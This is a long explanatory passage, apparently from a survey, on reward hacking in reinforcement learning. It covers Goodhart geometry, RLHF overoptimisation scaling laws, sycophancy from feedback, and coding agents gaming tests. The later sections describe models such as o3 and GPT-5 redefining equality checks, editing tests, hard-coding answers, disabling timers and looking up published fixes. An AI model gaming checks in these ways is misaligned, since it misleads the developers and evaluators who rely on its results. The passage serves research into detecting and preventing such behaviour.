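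Heavy tails can also make a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, a common way to limit optimisation, ineffective. Suppose that the starting policy's outputs score above $x$ on the proxy with probability $1/x^3$. A new policy could produce outputs that score above 1,000 1 per cent of the time, which would raise its average proxy score by about 10 or more. Its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting policy would be about 0.15. A second policy could achieve a similar gain by producing outputs that score above a million once in 100,000 times, with a divergence of only 0.0003. This second policy behaves almost exactly like the starting policy, so its average true value hardly changes.

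Light-tailed errors alone do not guarantee a good result, because the error may depend on the true value. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, the error averages zero at every level of true value, but only mediocre answers have any error. The highest-scoring answers are then nearly all mediocre ones with large errors, so stricter selection stops helping.

Kwa and colleagues tested which case applies in practice by examining two reward models, which are learned functions that predict human judgements of text. They sampled tens of thousands of texts, and most of the reward distributions looked light-tailed. They also searched for texts with unusually high rewards. A policy that produced the best of these texts 1 per cent of the time would have had a divergence of about 13 and raised average reward by less than 0.03. The policies possible in the heavy-tailed case therefore do not seem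 to be available for these reward models, although the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts. They suspect that when optimisation against a reward model makes language models worse, the cause is dependence between the error and the true value.

A designer can always remove a heavy tail by capping the reward, but this may create a new error. For example, if a trading agent receives the same capped penalty for a large loss and a ruinous one, it has no reason to distinguish between them.

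### Running out of room

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain the rise and fall geometrically, using the visit counts that also underlie the theorem on hackable rewards. In a finite environment, the possible visit counts form a solid with flat faces, and every corner corresponds to a deterministic policy. Each reward is again an arrow in the same space. Once any part that cannot affect the ranking of policies is removed from each reward, the angle between the proxy and the true reward measures how much they disagree.

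For example, a cleaning robot has 10 hours a day to clean offices, which take one hour each, and laboratories, which take two. The proxy reward is 1 for each clean room, but the owner values a clean laboratory as much as three clean offices. As vectors with the office value first, the proxy reward is (1, 1) and the owner's reward is (1, 3), about 27 degrees apart. At first, the robot cleans one office and one laboratory and stands idle for the rest of the day.

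| Stage of training | Offices | Laboratories | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| No idle time left | 3.3 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 13.3 |
| Highest proxy return | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

While the robot has idle time, training can move the visit counts straight in the direction of the proxy, and both returns rise. Fractions of a room are averages over many days. Once the robot has no idle time left, the visit counts have reached a face of the solid, and training has to continue along that face. Skipping one laboratory then gives the robot time for two more offices, which raises the proxy return by 1 and lowers the true return by 1.

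This account assumes that training roughly follows the path of steepest ascent, which increases the proxy return as fast as possible at each point. If the two rewards are less than 90 degrees apart and training starts in the interior, the true return must rise until the path meets a face. From then on, it may fall at any face. Karwowski and colleagues also show that the proxy gain per unit of distance shrinks as the path turns from one face to the next. Later stretches are therefore closer to perpendicular to the proxy reward and more likely to lower the true return.

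They tested this in small artificial worlds, including grids, random environments and branching trees. For each world they drew two random rewards, treated one as the true reward, and made a series of proxies by gradually blending it with the other. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. Because the rewards were random, this figure does not show how often this happens with rewards that people design.

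The geometry also suggests when to stop. Suppose the designer knows that the true reward is at most an angle $\theta$ from the proxy. Training should stop before the first step for which

$$\frac{J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_{i+1}) - J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_i)}{\lVert F^{\pi_{i+1}} - F^{\pi_i} \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert R_{\text{proxy}} \rVert$$

The left side is the proxy return gained per unit of distance between the old and new visit counts. The right side is the length of the proxy's arrow, again without the part that cannot affect the ranking, multiplied by the sine of the angle. If the left side is smaller than the right, at least one possible true reward would fall.

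For the cleaning robot, swapping one laboratory for two offices gains 1 over a distance of $\sqrt{5}$, or about 0.45 per unit. With $\theta$ at 27 degrees, the threshold is about 0.63, so the robot should stop as soon as it has no idle time left. If the designer were sure that the true reward was within 18 degrees, the threshold would be about 0.44 and training could safely continue to ten offices.

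In all of Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, the rule prevented the true reward from falling, but the average loss of reward ranged from 10 to 44 per cent, depending on the environment. The loss occurs because the rule stops training to protect against the worst true reward within the angle, even though most of the other candidates would have kept rising. The rule also requires the designer to estimate visit counts, which is demanding in a large environment, and to know an upper limit on the angle. If the real angle is larger than that limit, the result can be as bad as training without the rule.

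### Nine wrong rewards and larger networks

Pan and colleagues ran the first systematic experiment on stronger optimisation, using four environments. The tasks were to control some of the cars on a highway, set social-distancing rules during a simulated epidemic, dose insulin for a patient with type 1 diabetes, and fly a plane over a river in the Atari game Riverraid. For each of the nine proxies, they trained neural networks of many sizes, the largest having between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest.

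| Environment | Error in the proxy | Did the true reward fall? | Was there a sudden shift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average velocity instead of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Velocity measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Too little weight on health | No | No |
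| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Added penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk instead of financial cost | Yes | No |

In the traffic case with average velocity as the reward, behaviour changed suddenly as the networks got larger. Smaller networks let the automated cars merge from the ramp, which slowed the cars on the highway slightly. Above a certain size, the networks stopped the automated cars on the ramp instead. Average velocity jumped, and the average commute became much longer. Pan and colleagues call such a change a phase transition. Someone who had tested only the smaller networks would have had little warning of it.

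In the epidemic simulation, the larger networks' behaviour was less obviously bad. They tightened restrictions earlier and kept both infections and average restrictions low. But they imposed strict rules while hospitals were still fairly empty, which Pan and colleagues assumed would be politically damaging.

Whether the insulin case counts as a failure depends on how the true reward is defined. Larger networks gave more insulin and reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar. The true reward measured the expected cost to a patient with little money, at \$0.32 per unit of insulin and \$1,350 per emergency visit. At those prices, preventing one visit saves money only if it takes fewer than about 4,200 extra units. A patient who cared only about health would have preferred the larger network.

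Network size is only one kind of optimisation power, so Pan and colleagues varied three others:

- Training steps. In Riverraid, with too little weight on smooth movement, the true reward rose early in training and then fell as the proxy continued to rise.
- Action resolution. In traffic, they rounded each acceleration to the nearest multiple of a fixed number. Finer control left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward.
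- Observation quality. In the epidemic, they tested more of the population, which gave the agent better information about infections. The proxy reward showed no clear trend, and the true reward fell slightly.

In Riverraid, a proxy reward that put too little weight on smooth movement did no harm as networks grew, but it did harm as training continued. Whether a proxy counts as harmless can therefore depend on whether optimisation is strengthened through larger networks or longer training.

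A wrong proxy can remain useful, as the shooting penalty did. This proxy rewarded the plane for staying alive and shooting as little as possible, while the true reward was the game's score. Larger networks shot less, but they also steered better, survived longer and scored points by passing checkpoints. Some agents, however, got a high proxy reward by finding a bug that held the plane still at the start of a level while the game clock ran on.

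Pan and colleagues also checked whether the correlation between proxy and true rewards could identify the dangerous proxies. They measured it over 30 runs of each network, early in training and again when the network's proxy reward was highest. Proxies with very high correlations were harmless, and the worst hacking occurred with negative correlations. However, hacking also occurred when the correlation was clearly positive, as in the three-answer example.

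Pan and colleagues could not reliably detect the shift from behaviour either. They compared each network's actions with those of a smaller, trusted network and flagged large differences. They tried three versions of this test on five proxies, and each version did worse than chance or only slightly better on at least one proxy.

### Do more capable agents exploit rewards more?

Pan and colleagues expected reward hacking to become more common as models grew, but in later experiments larger or more capable models sometimes exploited a faulty reward more and sometimes less. Longer training on a faulty reward can still produce the rise and fall.

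Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, found results close to the 2022 pattern. They trained language models to write programs and rewarded them based on tests that contained three deliberate loopholes. A 14-billion-parameter model's pass rate on the faulty tests rose to 86 per cent, while its pass rate on a complete set of tests peaked at 49 per cent after about 100 training steps and then fell to 12 per cent. They also noticed that larger models began to reason explicitly about the proxy and how to satisfy it.

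Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, found that larger models hacked the reward less. The models answered questions about images and had to refuse dangerous requests, but the reward checked only the form of the answer and strongly favoured refusing. A larger model judged the answers, and the share it classed as reward hacking fell from 42.6 per cent for a model with 2 billion parameters to 18.3 per cent for one with 32 billion. Even so, 54.9 per cent of the 32-billion-parameter model's answers were worse than before reinforcement learning.

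The effect of model size on reward hacking can depend on the training algorithm. In a separate test, Yao and colleagues gave a reward of 5 for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for anything else. As models grew from 2 to 8 billion parameters, the hacking rate fell from 67.2 to 45.5 per cent with the DAPO algorithm but stayed at 67 to 68 per cent with RLOO.

Comparisons of finished models also give mixed results. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) gave models programming tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. More capable models generally cheated more, and GPT-5 cheated in 54 per cent of cases on one version of the benchmark. But Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. *EvilGenie* (2025) reports no significant overall trend over time, although more capable Anthropic reasoning models cheated less. Developers train their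 models differently, so these comparisons cannot isolate the effect of capability.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) had coding agents build large programs and measured the gap between their results on visible and hidden tests. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but every model had one. The gap partly reflects ordinary competence, because a weak model may pass simple visible tests and fail harder hidden ones without gaming the tests. More search did not reliably close the gap, and in several settings the largest gaps grew.

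The formula that Shang and colleagues used for policy gradients suggests why capability can have either effect. Training strengthens an exploit at a rate equal to its current probability multiplied by the difference between its reward and the model's average reward. Suppose an exploit always earns 1 and the model rarely uses it. If honest work earns 0.1 on average, the difference is 0.9. If honest work earns 0.9, the difference is only 0.1, and the exploit grows nine times more slowly from the same starting probability. However, a more capable model may also be more likely to find the exploit.

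This would explain much of the disagreement. Even a small model can refuse every request, so extra ability mainly helps with answering properly. Exploiting a flaw in a program's tests takes some skill, and a very small model may almost never do it by chance. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model with 4 billion parameters did not learn to exploit the reward in two of the settings, and the researchers suspect that the necessary behaviour occurred too rarely for the model to learn it.

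Experiments suggest that models are more likely to cheat when honest work is harder. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), most models hacked more often as tasks became harder. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes two models that switched from cheating to honest solutions during training and later went back to cheating. With easier problems, one of them never went back. The researchers then limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each training update, lowering the limit in stages from 50 to 10. Both models returned to cheating sooner at lower limits.

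## Rewards learned from human judgement

People can often recognise a good result that they cannot define. Anyone can see whether a robot has scrambled an egg, but to write a reward for the task, a designer would have to describe a scrambled egg in terms of the robot's sensor readings. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives this example as a reason to learn rewards from people instead. A person could demonstrate a task for the agent to copy, but this is hard if the robot has many joints and a body very unlike a human one. A person could also watch the agent and reward it directly, but this is impractical if the agent needs thousands of hours of practice.

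Christiano and colleagues had people judge less than 1 per cent of the agent's behaviour and trained a reward model to predict their judgements. This model then supplied the reward for everything the agent did. The approach became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In one test, a simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 judgements, which took a person less than an hour. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula for the same trick, but the resulting flip was much less elegant.

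### From choices to a reward

The method has four steps, which continue side by side throughout training:

1. The agent acts, and the system cuts short clips from its behaviour, each one or two seconds long.
2. A person watches two clips and picks the better one, calls them equal or declines to compare them.
3. A training algorithm adjusts the reward model to predict these choices.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to earn a high reward from the reward model.

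The third step needs a rule that connects rewards to choices. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians developed in 1952. Let $\hat{R}(A)$ be the total reward that the reward model gives to clip $A$. The predicted probability that a person prefers $A$ to $B$ is

$$\hat{P}(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\hat{R}(A)}}{e^{\hat{R}(A)} + e^{\hat{R}(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat{R}(A) - \hat{R}(B))}}$$

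Two clips with equal rewards each have a 50 per cent chance of being the person's choice. If $A$'s reward is higher by 1, its chance is 73 per cent, and if it is higher by 3, 95 per cent. The difference between two chess players' ratings predicts who will win in the same way.

For each comparison, the reward model's penalty is $-\log \hat{P}$, where $\hat{P}$ is the probability it gave to the person's choice. If the model gave $A$ a 73 per cent chance, the penalty is 0.31 when the person picks $A$ and 1.31 when the person picks $B$. Training lowers the total penalty. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10 per cent chance that the person answered at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the right choice is obvious.

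The method nearly matched training on the true reward in eight simulated robotics tasks, using 700 comparisons per task. Atari games were harder, but agents still learned a good deal in most of them from 5,500 comparisons per game.

### What the judge can see

Krakovna and colleagues point out that a learned reward can be wrong because the human feedback is faulty or because the reward model generalises badly from it. The standard example of faulty feedback is a simulated robot hand that was meant to grasp an object. OpenAI reports that the hand instead moved between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. Human evaluators comparing clips preferred those of the hovering hand, and training reinforced the behaviour they preferred, so the agent did not need any concept of deception.

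A reward model that predicted these judges' choices perfectly would still have rewarded hovering, so more comparisons of the same kind would not have helped. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

Human judges can also mislead an agent when they try to help it. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) compared human judges with a program that chose clips by the game's own score. Agents trained on the human choices played clearly worse in three of the nine games. People tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction, which acted as a shaping reward, and some agents got stuck repeating fruitless behaviour. But a similar habit had helped in Christiano and colleagues' experiments with the racing game Enduro, where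 people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car.

### Behaviour that nobody judged

The reward model must also score behaviour unlike any in its comparisons. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward model learned only part of the true reward. In Pong, a simple version of table tennis, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so rallies could go on forever.

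Ibarz and colleagues tested this more directly. They took reward models from successful training runs, stopped updating them, and used them to train new agents from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents found loopholes in the reward models, and the predicted reward rose sharply while the game score collapsed. As in the learned version of Doom, the agents had reached situations that the training data did not cover.

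When the reward model kept learning alongside the agent, such loopholes did not last. As soon as an exploit became common, it appeared in the clips people were comparing. They preferred other clips, so the exploit stopped earning reward. Performance still dropped temporarily in some runs, especially when the labels contained errors. This correction also requires judges to recognise the exploit, which the people watching the robot hand could not do.

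Language models brought the method into wide use, and the same problem appeared there. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts. People preferred the best model's summaries to those by the people who wrote the posts about 65 per cent of the time, even after a correction for length. The researchers then used an earlier reward model to train a series of policies, each optimised more strongly than the last, and asked people to judge the summaries. As the optimisation grew stronger, the summaries improved at first and then got worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

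The reward model was also biased towards longer summaries. When people improved a summary by making it shorter, other people preferred the improved version 76 per cent of the time, but the reward model gave it the higher score only 63 per cent of the time. Still, the reward model was a better target than ROUGE, a standard formula that compares a summary's wording with a reference summary. Optimising ROUGE stopped improving the summaries sooner, and the best ones it produced were considerably worse.

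### Measuring overoptimisation

Paying people to judge every stage of such an experiment is expensive, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI replaced the people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. They treated its scores as the true reward. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used these labels to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

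They used two methods of optimisation. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. Best-of-$n$ sampling leaves it alone, draws $n$ answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases they measured how far the resulting policy had moved from the original one by $d$, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. For best-of-$n$ this depends only on $n$:

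$$d = \sqrt{\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}}$$

The best of 1,000 answers is at a distance of about 2.4, and the best of 60,000 at about 3.2. With the starting policy's gold score set to 0, these formulas fitted the average gold scores:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ describes the initial gain, and $\beta$ describes how quickly that gain turns into a loss. Their values differ between the two methods. For best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, where it equals $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.2, drawing about 1,400 answers would give the highest gold score, 1.25. Halving $\beta$ would double both the distance to the peak and its height. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$.

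Larger proxy reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so the language model could move further before the gold score fell. Each tenfold increase in the proxy's size changed the coefficients by about the same amount, but with reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ was nearly the same for all sizes. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

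More labels also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. The researchers optimised language models of only two sizes. The model with 6 billion parameters gained less than the one with 1.2 billion, because it started from a higher score, but both peaked at almost the same distance.

The formulas describe averages over many prompts, and single prompts are much messier. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" These were some of the answers that a small proxy selected:

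| Answers drawn | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A rambling passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A definition of a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A description of a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy selected the right answer when it had ten to choose from, but selected nonsense when it had 100. The gold model was not a perfect judge either, since it scored the pothole above the sponge. The experiment measures only how far a proxy departs from the labels it learned from. Its main limitation, according to Gao and colleagues, is that it would not detect an error in the labels themselves, such as a preference for hovering hands.

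### More data and fresher labels

Developers can collect new comparisons during training and refit the reward model, as Ibarz and colleagues did. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit for reinforcement learning. If the coefficients stay the same and the policy covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score rises by

$$\beta\, d \log k$$

Going from one stage to two therefore adds as much as going from two to four, or from four to eight. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that later work on repeated retraining also found slower overoptimisation but diminishing gains.

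Some newer methods train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, but they have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4 to judge the answers and found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods. Correcting for length did not stop the decline in answer quality and may have made it worse.

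The 2022 experiments did not produce a clear formula for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. With $M$ comparisons and a policy that may move up to a divergence of $K$ from the original, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

The dependence on $M$ comes from a simple model. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, so at best they can be used to identify the best of those answers. If the true rewards of the answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best of $m$ answers is expected to be about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the average. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million doubles $\log M$ but raises the limit on the gain by only about 41 per cent.

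This picture assumes that answers carry no information about each other unless someone has compared them, whereas a real reward model generalises across answers. Even so, the formula closely fitted experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. It also suggests how far to optimise. The divergence $K$ should grow with $\log M$, so ten times as much data justifies raising $K$ by only about 2.3.

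Larger reward models and more data have therefore made it possible to optimise further before the true reward falls, though each further gain requires a larger increase in model size or data. Some newer reward models also generate written reasoning before giving a verdict. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) notes that researchers now distinguish a reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons from the quality of the policy trained on it, which is the more useful test of a proxy. Systematic errors in the labels are a separate problem. Aouad and colleagues' formula still held when they added random noise to the labels, but unlike a bias shared by most judges, random noise averages out with enough data.

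### Flattery

A tendency to prefer agreement would bias human judgements. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and users found that it flattered them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, especially when a model endorses a user's false belief. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

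Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes weakened the influence of the main reward signal. OpenAI also said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records that a user liked an answer at the time, and people may sincerely like an answer that is bad for them.

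Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how a modest bias in the reward can have a large effect on behaviour. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief 30 per cent of the time, and every agreeing answer earns 0.5 more reward than every correcting one. Optimisation with strength $\beta$, defined as in the earlier example with three answers, multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{0.5\beta}$. The model then agrees 54 per cent of the time at $\beta = 2$ and 90 per cent at $\beta = 6$. A model that reliably gives the right answer whatever the user believes is largely protected. If it agreed only 0.1 per cent of the time at the start, it would still agree only 2 per cent of the time at $\beta = 6$.

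Whether the reward favours agreement depends on how strongly judges prefer it as well as how often. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference in reward between two answers equals the logarithm of the odds that a judge prefers the first. If 60 per cent of judges prefer the agreeing answer in nine out of ten pairs, and 99 per cent prefer the correction in the tenth, the nine pairs contribute 9 × 0.405 ≈ 3.6 in favour of agreement and the tenth contributes 4.6 against it, so the reward favours correction on average.

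Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added either a user's mistaken suggestion or a challenge to the model's answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts, the answers that agreed scored higher on average. As $n$ increased, best-of-$n$ sampling made agreement more common on these prompts and less common on the others, so the same optimisation can make a model more sycophantic or more truthful, depending on which answers the reward favours.

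They also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would prevent optimisation from increasing agreement. Applying this penalty requires a program that detects when an answer endorses a false belief. The program would make mistakes, and training could exploit them.

It is less clear how much of this bias comes from human judges. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large collections of human comparisons. It used a language model to grade how far each answer agreed with the user and whether agreement was appropriate. In HH-RLHF, a collection published by Anthropic, judges preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5 per cent of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9 per cent, a difference of 10.6 percentage points. The difference was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where users of a public website vote on answers, and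 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which recruited judges in five countries.

Much of this preference was reasonable, because the differences were often largest where the user was right. But when users made mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, the difference was 23.4 points in favour of the agreeable answer in Chatbot Arena and 2.3 points against it in Community Alignment. The bias therefore seems to depend on who judges, what they see and what researchers ask them to do, all of which developers can change.

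These results are compatible with those of Shapira and colleagues. If most users in the data are right, judges will correctly prefer answers that agree with those users, and a reward model may learn that agreement is good in general. It will then over-reward agreement with users who are wrong. This error comes from the reward model's generalisation, not from the judges. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest checking the balance of claims in the data before training, so that agreement does not earn reward where a correction is needed.

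Replacing people with an AI judge does not necessarily remove the bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that were likely to make an AI judge favour sycophantic answers. They trained a small language model with grading instructions that emphasised these values. It agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than a model trained with instructions that played them down.

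Some flattery may also have little to do with a reward for flattery. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) proposes that models endorse false claims because they give too much weight to the user's position when they take in information from a conversation. A further result from Bhattacharjee and colleagues fits this account. They tested 14 finished models without further training and found that placing a description of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points, the largest effect they measured.

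## Passing the test without doing the task

A program can grade some tasks without predicting what people would prefer, for example by comparing a number with the known answer or by running software and checking whether the output is right. An agent can't improve its grade through flattery, and the check is easy to repeat. But somebody still has to design the check, and it can have gaps. Evolutionary algorithms were exploiting such gaps before language models could write useful code.

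GenProg is an evolutionary algorithm that repairs faulty software. Its fitness function is the number of tests a candidate program passes. Lehman and colleagues report that researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried it on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. The tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list every time, which passed because an empty list has nothing out of order.

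A correct sorting program has to put the numbers in order and keep all of them, but the tests checked only the order. The omission was easy to make because a human programmer would be unlikely to submit a sorting program that discards its input. Lehman and colleagues remark that people write tests with human coders in mind.

In other experiments, the fitness function compared each program's output with the correct output, which the researchers kept in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores, although they were still broken. One candidate had deleted all the text files when it ran, and the test function then gave full marks to it and all the others. In another project, the researchers limited how much processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever and so used none. In each case, the researchers eventually got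 working repairs by changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviour.

### Tests as a reward for language models

Developers now use tests as a reward when they train language models to program. In the simplest version, the model receives a problem and writes several solutions. A grading program runs each solution on a set of tests and gives a reward of 1 if it passes them all and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm then makes the successful solutions more likely. When the model works as an agent, it can also run commands and read and edit files over many steps before the grader checks the result.

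A set of tests is a proxy for working software. Suppose that a program should return $f(x)$ for every input $x$, and that the tests check the inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$. For a submitted program $g$, the two rewards are

$$R_{\text{proxy}}(g) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } g(x_i) = f(x_i) \text{ for } i = 1, \dots, n \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$$R_{\text{true}}(g) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } g(x) = f(x) \text{ for every } x \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

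A program that stores the expected answers to the $n$ tests and returns 0 for any other input has a proxy reward of 1. If the input is a 32-bit integer and there are 20 tests, the tests cover 20 of about 4.3 billion possible inputs.

Tests still work well in ordinary programming because people usually try to solve the whole problem, and a program written that way rarely gets 20 varied cases right and most of the others wrong. Passing the tests is weaker evidence that a program is correct once training selects programs for passing, just as the achievement tests Campbell described became less informative once teachers aimed at the scores.

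*Steering RL Training*, a post on the Alignment Forum, shows how quickly a model can find such a gap during training. The researchers trained a Qwen language model on problems that it could either solve or bypass by overwriting the function that ran the tests. In every run they observed, the model learned to overwrite the function within about 80 to 100 training steps. When they evaluated it afterwards, it did so 79 per cent of the time.

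Most published measurements come from evaluations of finished models, where a high score earns the model no reward. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, treats cheating in its evaluations as evidence of what the models learned in training, since the evaluation tasks are presumably similar to the training tasks. Like many of these studies, it uses "reward hacking" to mean any kind of cheating on a task.

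### Special cases, edited tests and stored answers

In 2025, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its own evaluation records for cheating. It distinguished agents that gamed the grader from agents that found a solution they were not supposed to have.

One common way to game a grader is to write a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected values, without a method that works for other inputs. A related trick is to remove whatever produces the error. In an example from CAISI, OpenAI's o4-mini had to fix a bug that made a built-in check fail under certain conditions, and it disabled the check. CAISI found that o4-mini had passed 5 of 498 tasks with such tricks, and found no cases among the four other models it examined on the same benchmark.

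An agent with access to the tests can also change them, for instance by replacing an expected value. If the test files are protected, it may still be able to change how the comparison works. METR describes how OpenAI's o3, when asked to write a fast program for a graphics chip, tampered with the scorer's check that the program's output equalled a correct result. o3 redefined "equal" so that any comparison with its output succeeded. On a similar task, o3 found the correct answer in the scorer's memory and returned it. It also disabled the step that made the timer wait for the chip to finish, so the program appeared to take almost no time.

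The remaining strategy is to look up the answer. Many benchmarks use old problems whose solutions are public. CAISI found that GPT-5 and o3 had looked up published solutions to puzzles from past hacking competitions. On tasks that involved repairing real software, o3 twice downloaded a later version and read how somebody had fixed the bug. Programmers normally look things up too, but a new bug has no published fix, so we can learn little from the result about how the agent would handle one.

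Many attempts fail. Several models edited tests on the software-repair benchmark, but the scoring system restored the originals before grading. METR saw agents write code to read the answers to a programming contest when no answers were there. It counted these attempts as reward hacking because training might have instilled the habit, but acknowledged that they may not be cheating.

### Tests that no correct program can pass

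Deciding whether a solution is a cheat can take an expert a long time. *ImpossibleBench* avoids this problem by using tests that contradict the written description of the task, so any pass is a cheat. In one version, a language model altered a single expected value, so that a function that should return 2 would pass only if it returned 3. In the other, it added a second test that contradicted an existing one. The agents had instructions to follow the written description over the tests, not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if they found an error.

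The researchers made 103 impossible tasks from LiveCodeBench, which asks for single functions, and 349 from SWE-bench, which asks for repairs to large software projects. Each task came in both versions. GPT-5's cheating rate depended heavily on the details:

| Task | Conditions | GPT-5's cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single function, contradictory tests | Looser instructions | 92% |
| Single function, contradictory tests | Strict instructions | 1% |
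| Single function, one altered value | Strict instructions | 2.9% |
| Software repair, one altered value | Strict instructions | 76% |
| Software repair, contradictory tests | Looser instructions | 66% |
| Software repair, contradictory tests | Strict instructions | 54% |
| Software repair, contradictory tests | Strict instructions and a way to ask for human help | 9% |

The looser instructions were to implement the function as specified and leave the tests alone, with no mention that the tests might be wrong. On the original tasks, the wording made no statistically significant difference to how well the models did.

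In the last row, the agent could end the run by submitting a phrase that flagged the task for a person. Without this option, each time an agent failed the tests, it was shown the failures and had to try again. The option cut o3's cheating rate from 49 to 12 per cent but reduced Claude Opus 4.1's much less. Some of the cheating by OpenAI's models therefore seems to have happened because they had no useful way to report that the task was broken.

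Models also cheated in different ways. On the contradictory software tasks, editing the tests accounted for more than 79 per cent of the cheating by the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder. GPT-5 and o3 also wrote special cases, redefined comparisons, and wrote functions that counted how often a test called them and returned a different answer the second time. Making the tests read-only was therefore particularly effective against Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost nothing, but the models then did worse on the original tasks.

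*ImpossibleBench* found more cheating on tasks whose original versions were easier, which seems to conflict with the experiments in which models cheated more on harder tasks. But no task in *ImpossibleBench* can be passed honestly, so difficulty can't make honest work less attractive. It can only make cheating harder, because an agent may have to understand a large project before it can cheat on that project's tests.

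### Cheating rates in 2025 and 2026

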